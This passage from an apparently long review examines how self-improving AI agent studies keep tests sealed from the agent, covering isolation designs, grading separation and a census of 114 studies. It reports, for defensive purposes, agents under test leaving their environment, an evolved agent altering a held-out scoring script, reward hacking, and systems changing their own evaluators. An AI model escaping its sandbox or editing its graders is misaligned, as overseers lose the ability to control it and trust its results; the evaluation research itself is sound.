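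The instructions also require an agent that accidentally comes across protected material to record the incident and leave the material out of its training data and its decisions about updates. The rule is sensible for honest mistakes, and the record lets researchers judge whether a run is still usable. But it depends on the agent noticing the exposure and complying, and a model cannot reliably ignore something already in its context. The agent also has network access, and all four benchmarks are public. The controller keeps its own copy of the evaluation data private, but RSI-Env appears to rely on instructions to keep the agent away from the copies on the web.

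### Gains and losses

The controller tested each final version three times on every question. The table gives results for the Self runs that received no benchmark feedback. The figures are average accuracy, except for Terminal-Bench, where a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds.

| Version | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
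|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open-General | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning goal | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Agentic goal | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge goal | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Some of these gains are too large to be explained by chance in the final test. Each GPQA Diamond figure is based on 594 attempts at 198 questions. If the attempts at a question are independent, the Open-General gain of 8.0 points has a standard error of at most 2.7 points. But chance could easily explain the same run's gain in mathematics, which is three more correct attempts out of 90, and the agentic run's gain on Terminal-Bench, which is two more tasks out of 89.

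In the knowledge run, the GPQA Diamond score fell by 12.2 points, more than four standard errors, although the agent was instructed to preserve other abilities. The agent had no results from that benchmark, so it had no direct way to detect the drop. Across all twelve runs without benchmark feedback, including those with Teachers, 18 of the 48 scores rose, 25 fell and five stayed the same.

The knowledge run is also the best evidence that an updated system can continue improving itself. The original system scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, then raised its score to 85.0% by rewriting its scaffold. The new version wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Each gain is a little over two standard errors. Qu and colleagues report only one run per setting, so we don't know how often other runs would repeat this sequence.

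### Did withholding the results hurt?

The Benchmark-Guided runs allow a rough comparison between runs with and without feedback. With feedback, the Self system scored 60.0% in mathematics, compared with 53.3% for the run with only a reasoning goal, and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 14.6% for the run with only an agentic goal. On SimpleQA, the run with feedback scored 65.6%, far below the knowledge run's 88.0% and the original's 82.0%. The highest Self score in mathematics, 70.0%, came from the agentic run, which had neither the benchmark nor a goal related to mathematics.

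These single runs show that feedback alone doesn't prevent a system from getting worse, particularly when the controller accepts any version that works. They can't establish how much difference the missing feedback made.

An agent can write its own development tests to replace some of the missing information. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares scores on visible development cases with scores on hidden ones. Choosing the best of eight attempts by development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from choosing by hidden score. The agents in RSI-Env were given no development cases and had to invent their own tests, so choosing by those tests would probably achieve less than half that gain.

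Development tests are much less useful when the final test varies something they leave out. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 51 robot-engineering tasks and graded the finished work under hidden conditions. In one group of tasks, agents trained programs to control a simulated robot and could get scores from an evaluation service as they worked. The service was useful, since the submitted version beat the agent's first attempt in 29 of 36 sessions. Where agents could practise on the tasks used in the final evaluation, the development score was within five points of the official score.

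Two other subtasks added disturbances that the agents never saw during development. Official scores on these subtasks were 19 and 41 points below the development scores. Several agents practised on disturbances they had invented, but none closed the gap. Some of the drop would probably occur with any control program, because a disturbed scene is harder. Researchers could estimate how much by taking a program that nobody had tuned with the evaluation service and testing it with and without the disturbances.

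### What has to stay out of reach

RSI-Env's instructions list most of the material that could reveal a benchmark, but the list should also include logs. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's environment. Read-only storage prevents the agent from changing files, but the agent must also be unable to read sealed material.

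| Material | What it could reveal or affect | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact questions, which the agent could train on | Storage that the agent cannot open |
| Answers | The required output | A grading process separate from the one that runs the agent's code |
| Task identifiers | Which public task to look up | Neutral names in anything the agent sees |
| Grader files | Test cases and scoring rules | Separate storage and a separate process |
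| Trajectories (records of attempts) | Questions, and often working solutions | Storage that the agent cannot open |
| Caches | Leftover copies of any of the above | A new environment for each evaluation |
| Logs | Scores and test output, as well as the evidence for the reported result | Append-only records outside the agent's environment |

An append-only record accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so a failed run stays on record. The agent writes its own journal and needs to read it, so researchers should not treat the journal as the official history. RSI-Env's controller keeps a separate list of versions that the agent cannot edit. In some tasks, RLE-Bench similarly keeps a ledger of the agent's actions and gives a score of zero if the ledger is missing or fails verification.

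### Building the boundaries

Separate folders offer little protection if the grader later runs the agent's code next to the answers. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a framework called SplitBench that applies a standard security principle, which is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. For the running example's 30 sealed bugs, it would work as follows:

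1. The coding agent works in an environment that contains only public material. When it finishes, the framework shuts that environment down and copies out the files the agent changed.
2. The framework puts those files into a fresh environment with no network connection and runs them on the test inputs. It uses a new environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark ran together.
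3. A separate trusted process, which holds the expected answers, checks the outputs and decides whether the fix passes. Only the people running the evaluation see the result.

Grading begins after submission, so the agent cannot use the verdict to revise its work. The answers never enter an environment that the agent or its code controls. Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret, so researchers can publish the grading code. In a self-improvement loop, they would also have to keep the verdicts out of later rounds to avoid adaptive reuse.

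SplitBench also limits which websites the agent can contact while it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their environment, and METR linked this mainly to an interest in how the scorer worked. Limits on network access therefore have to be enforced from outside the agent's environment. Even then, the agent could find a published solution on a permitted site, because a list of permitted sites controls only where the agent connects, not what it does there.

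The protection is affordable but doesn't suit every task. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two coding benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10. On the same work, SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders 98.7% of the time. Of the remaining 22 tasks, 14 needed something the design excludes, such as a service that keeps running or a measurement of speed. The other eight had different problems, including two whose reference solutions failed their own tests. A study that used only the converted tasks would measure slightly different skills from the original benchmarks.

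### Scoring saved versions after the run

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) saved the program an agent produced in each of 15 rounds and scored them all on held-out data after the run. This gave them a full progress curve, rather than a single final score, without sending any held-out score back to the agent.

Their study tested whether a short statement of values in the agent's instructions changes the programs it writes. The agent knew the task and could measure its work on a development set, so the study withheld much less from it than RSI-Env does. In Circle Packing, for example, the agent worked on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, and the final scorer used 38 even numbers. A program that only stored good arrangements for the odd numbers would gain nothing from them in the final score.

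Before the run, scripts checked the task files for leaked answers and for faults in the scoring. Such checks are easy to run and can catch an answer key left in the starting folder. They can't detect answers that the model remembers from training, and a script that looks for exact copies could miss a reworded answer. The framework also restored the agent's fixed instructions at the start of every round, so an edit to the safety rules could not carry over from one round to the next.

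Liang and colleagues ran each condition ten times per task, which allows much firmer comparisons than RSI-Env's single runs. Across the six tasks, agents told to prefer bold changes scored higher than agents given no values, and agents told to be conservative scored lower. The main comparison used the program from the last round, so the held-out scores were used to check the program and not to select it.

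Saving every version is easy when the product is one program. An RSI-Env version also includes a scaffold and possibly a newly trained model, so researchers would have to keep much more and run it all again. The controller did save the accepted versions, so Qu and colleagues could report the intermediate 85.0% for the knowledge run.

### When isolation changes the test set

Some tests cannot run in the isolated environments used to protect them. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to repair software and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified. Without access to the open internet, it could grade only 483 of the 500 problems.

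Isolation caused nine of the 17 exclusions, because those problems have tests that contact live websites and time out even when the fix is correct. The other eight have unrelated defects: three have recorded test names that don't match the logs, two have environments in which the tests no longer load, two have reference fixes that fail, and one passes its tests before anyone edits the code.

Liu and colleagues identified the first nine by looking for problems that models had solved with network access but that timed out in every isolated run. They kept problems that timed out in both settings, since isolation had not caused the slowness. This is better than dropping every problem that fails offline, because some of those may simply be hard.

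All of the study's SWE-bench Verified scores use the same 483 problems, so the smaller model's rise from 47.4% to 65.0% is a like-for-like comparison, but neither figure covers the full benchmark of 500. The model's final score on all 500 would be between 62.8% and 66.2%, depending on how it did on the 17 excluded problems. Liu and colleagues also compare an earlier version's 62.0% with the 61.5% published for a rival model, FrogNano. If the rival's figure covers all 500 problems, the exclusions alone could account for that half-point lead. The reduced set needs its own evaluator version, like the revised suites in METR's time horizon.

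Leaving the environment open would have distorted the scores far more. In 60 trials without the protections, a larger model passed 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% under isolation. Nineteen of the 39 successful runs used material that the protections normally remove or block. Losing 17 problems is a minor drawback by comparison, provided that the study reports which ones it lost.

### Replication and hidden faults

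RSI-Env withholds its benchmarks from the agent, but they are public. Another team could test the final versions of the agent on them if it had the saved systems and the exact 500 questions drawn from SimpleQA. Repeating the improvement runs would be harder, because the published setup uses 64 graphics processors to train and run the models.

If a benchmark is kept secret from everyone but its owner, outside researchers can't repeat even the final measurement without the owner's cooperation. Publishing the questions after the study would let them repeat it, but later models may then train on those questions, a risk Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their plan to release RLE-Bench. One compromise is to release the tasks from a finished study and draw new ones for the next, although scores on the two sets would then need to be put on a common scale.

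Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) warns that faults in an agent evaluation often produce plausible numbers instead of an obvious failure. In one case, recorded customer-service conversations were regraded using new criteria or a rebuilt test environment that lacked some of its original tools. This changed scores on airline tasks by −7 to +2.5 points and lowered some telecom scores by as much as 82 points. Although an 82-point drop would raise suspicion, a two-point error in a secret test could go unnoticed for years.

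Strong protections don't fix weak tests either. Houlamy and colleagues found no way around SplitBench's protections, but the original tests accepted work that did not solve the problem in at least 34 of the 180 converted tasks. Two of their conversions also contained errors that the review had missed.

Researchers can find many such faults without showing the tests to the agent or its developers. Before accepting a converted task, Houlamy and colleagues checked that the reference solution passed, that an unchanged copy of the starting files failed, and that plausible wrong solutions got the same result as under the original grader. For a new secret benchmark with no original grader, a reviewer who does not work on the agent could write the wrong solutions and decide which should fail. Researchers could then publish how many solutions of each kind the grader classified correctly, while keeping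 the tests private.

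## How often published studies keep the test apart: a census of 114 studies

Most of the studies described so far are about evaluators, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. Chen and colleagues used the full texts of published self-improvement studies to code how each one tested its result. Of the 90 studies at the centre of their census, 54 (60%) evaluated the result on tasks that were not used to choose what to keep. The share was 45% among the studies that a person also coded.

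### Which studies the census covers

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 106 had appeared since the start of September, so the census describes a very young literature.

Eligible studies had to run a loop that proposes and keeps changes, report an experiment and claim an improvement, though studies whose loops failed also counted. Screening removed 59 records, mostly surveys, position papers, pure theory, and benchmarks without their own improving system. Of the 114 studies left, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation. The figures below are for the 90 unless stated otherwise.

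A search for one phrase misses similar work under other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the same coding to 20 well-known systems that another survey had picked as representative, 18 of which the search had not found. Nine of the 20 (45%) had an evaluation fully separate from selection.

### How far to trust the coding

The dataset has 30 items for each study, or 3,420 codes in total. A language model read every paper and proposed the codes, each with a pointer to the supporting passage. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them.

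The model's mistakes affected the main figure. The two codings agreed for only 67% of studies on whether the evaluation tasks were unused for selection. Cohen's kappa was 0.36 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One sampled study was ineligible. The model had classified 19 of the other 29 as having a fully separate evaluation, but the final count was 12.

Chen and colleagues then tightened the rules and recoded the affected items, again with the model's help. But nobody checked most of the codes for the 85 studies outside the sample. Of those studies, 64% have a separate evaluation, compared with 41% of the studies in the sample. The census therefore probably overstates how common separate evaluations are.

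The human-checked figure of 45% comes from 10 of the 22 sampled studies that call their system recursively self-improving. The 95% interval is roughly 27% to 65%, so the true share could be well under half or close to the census figure.

### Where the separation breaks down

| How the study evaluates its result | Studies |
|---|---|
| On tasks unused for any selection | 54 |
| On tasks also used for some selection | 14 |
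| With only part of the main result on held-out tasks | 5 |
| Without stating how the evaluation tasks relate to the loop | 8 |
| With no evaluation beyond the development tasks | 9 |

A looser count that includes the first four rows reaches 81 studies, or 90%. The studies that raise the share from 60% to 90% have some kind of outside test but used it for selection, applied it to only part of the result, or left its role unclear.

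The 14 studies in the second row used their evaluation tasks to make choices, such as which checkpoint to keep, or reported the best score they had seen. Of all 90 studies, 11 report the checkpoint that did best on the benchmark itself. This inflates the score, just as picking the best of a run of useless proposals does. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 7.5 points too high on average if their errors were independent.

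Chen and colleagues cite direct evidence of this effect from Athanor, a system that automates research on model training. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, and 19 of them had a first score higher than the average of their later scores.

The fourth row needs more caution because the codes cover only what a paper reports. Some of those eight teams may have kept their tasks apart without saying so. Teams may also have run controls that most papers don't mention. For example, 17 studies report a run with shuffled feedback, but others may have done one without reporting it.

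In 14 studies (not the same 14 as above), the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of them report no fixed external reference governing the changes, so their development scores are open to evaluator drift, though their final results may not be.

A grader's bias can also affect the audit, as in the SEAL case. In 34 studies, the development signal included a model judge or the system's own judgement. Of the 25 studies with at least some open-ended output, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no audit.

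Very few studies let a reader compare development and audit scores as the run progresses. Thirty-nine studies audit more than one round or checkpoint, but only 10 report both scores for the same rounds. Even among the 45 studies that claim their gains build up over time, only seven report both.

Practice may be improving. The evaluation was fully separate in 46% of the 26 studies posted before September 2026 and in 66% of the 64 posted later. This 19-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −3 to 40), and most of the codes assigned to these studies have not been checked.

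### When development and audit scores part

Of the 114 studies, 24 report development gains that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. Of these 24, 22 are among the 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving. Another 64 of the 90 don't report the scores needed to compare development and audit results. In the remaining four, the development and audit scores agreed.

These cases can show how the two scores differ, but dividing 22 by 26 does not establish that development scores mislead 85% of the time. Researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when they differ. In six of the 24 cases, the gap is for a baseline, an unpromoted candidate or a version with parts removed, not the proposed method. The two blind codings also agreed poorly on this item (a kappa of 0.26).

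*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley-Gödel search (HGM), which bases each edit on one attempt at one task. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Both searches edited the code around a frozen Qwen model, using 60 exercises from Polyglot. Liu and colleagues then froze the resulting agents and tested them on two benchmarks of repairs to real software.

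| | Original agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, held out | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, held out | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The agent gained 42.4 points on the evolution tasks, but 10.0 and 13.3 points elsewhere. Overfitting may not explain the difference, because repairing a large codebase is a different job from solving a short exercise. Liu and colleagues also report a score of 93.3%, apparently on all 225 Polyglot exercises. If so, the agent did about as well on the 165 exercises outside the search as on the 60 inside it. It would then have become good at that kind of exercise in general, with only some of the skill carrying over to repairs.

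The held-out gains are also less certain than they look. Judging by the percentages, each benchmark had about 60 tasks, so the gains would be six and eight tasks. Treating the scores as independent, each gain is about one and a half standard errors, and the combined gain is about two. HGM's loss on SWE-bench Pro would be two tasks, which chance could easily explain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent searches they could run.

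They also moved an agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified to two DeepSeek models, where its code raised the scores by 16.7 and 30.0 points. This is good evidence that the code does not depend on one model. But the same 60 tasks had guided the search, so the gains are little evidence of how the agent would do on new tasks.

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) improved the scaffold around Claude Opus 4.8 while trying to keep the search from overfitting to its own tasks. Their method limits how many edits a candidate can combine and tightens that limit as the run goes on. Before any scoring, a critic rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. A candidate can score below the best so far only by as much as an unchanged scaffold's score varies by chance, and any extra running cost must come with a large enough gain. The system also marks for deletion any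 parts that have stopped helping.

Chen and colleagues highlight the version of the search without these constraints. It scored 92.8 on the tasks that guided it, the highest of any version, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. On outside benchmarks it averaged 40.3, within a point of the score of the scaffold the search started from.

With the constraints, the development score could understate the improvement. The scaffold evolved on legal tasks gained only 1.1 points on those tasks, but 2.3 points on 40 held-out legal tasks and at least 3.5 on each of three other benchmarks of professional work. The comparison removed all the constraints at once, so it can't show which of them mattered, but it suggests that how a loop searches affects how well its gains transfer.

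**ECG-RSI's later rounds.** *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The system makes altered recordings for training and measures them again to confirm that each alteration worked. It uses the model's errors to propose new kinds of training, then compares these on a separate selection set.

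Over three rounds, the error rate on the data that supplied the feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. The average gain across seven external benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Scores on three of the seven fell in the third round.

The overall improvement is still large. Average accuracy on the question-answering benchmarks rose from 34.57% to 56.04%, and the average F1 score on the classification benchmarks, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 24.27 to 34.03. But about four-fifths of the combined gain came in the first round, and the third round added almost nothing. Diminishing returns are normal, but a reader who saw only the first and last scores would not know about them.

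### AIDE²: what transferred from the selection tasks

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. Each candidate version works on a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm, with a fixed amount of money for each task. It sees a public score as it works. When it finishes, the harness scores its chosen solutions on private data, and the average private score determines whether it replaces the incumbent.

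Like SEAL's hidden check, the private scores decide promotions, so they are part of the development signal. The agent that writes the next candidate can also read the resulting grades. In the main run, 99 proposals led to seven promotions, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues do not claim that this rise shows gains beyond the selection tasks.

They tested the original agent, the incumbent from step 47 and the final agent from step 85 on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search.

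| Benchmark | Kind of work | Best of the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Research code | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | Step 47 |

Both evolved agents beat the original on all four benchmarks. The final agent also matched or beat a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The weather result is notable because the selection tasks included nothing like it, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The step 85 agent had a higher selection grade than the step 47 agent, but each did better on half of the outside tests, so the later promotions did not improve results on every test.

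Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended work better. On a separate set of tasks about speeding up low-level programs, the evolved agent's rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent, although the loop had not selected for this. Chen and colleagues record that an evolved agent altered a held-out scoring script, so keeping the evaluation tasks out of selection doesn't protect the grader from being edited.

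Srikanth and colleagues tested whether a better research agent is also better at improving other agents. They had a discovered agent and the engineers' agent each do the rewriting three times from the same starting point. The two groups of runs finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the researchers report as inconclusive.

Two more full runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the loop did not need one lucky run to find rewrites it could accept. The transfer results, however, come from agents in the main run. Relying on a single run is common in the census, where only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) audited two or more runs of the whole loop.

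### A standard for reporting evaluator changes

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Every study should describe its development signal and its audit, explain how it chose the reported checkpoint, and give the number of candidates and runs. Researchers who claim that the final system is better should compare it with the original on tasks that were not used for any selection. To claim that gains build up, they should audit the system at rounds chosen in advance and report the development scores for the same rounds.

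If the evaluator changed, the standard asks researchers to report what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. The evaluator log in the METR case has fields for all four. For a model judge that receives new instructions halfway through a run, the entries could be:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | The instructions tell the judge to ignore the length of an explanation |
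| Why | The judge had passed wrong answers with long explanations |
| Who authorised it | A researcher who does not work on the agent |
| Scores on a fixed reference | The judge agreed with experts on 150 of 200 labelled answers before the change and 168 after |

The first three entries explain the decision, and the last is evidence about its effect. Agreement with the experts rose from 75% to 84%, so the new judge appears more accurate on answers like these, provided the 200 answers and their labels stayed the same.

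Like the Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor, the labelled answers check only the judge. To compare the original and current agents, the researchers would still have to run the new judge on saved answers from both.

The eight studies with no reported external reference would have to add one to complete the last entry. The standard also covers human repairs to the system, such as the 113 harness repairs in the robot kitchen study, because these can raise the score even when the loop contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many studies already report all of this.
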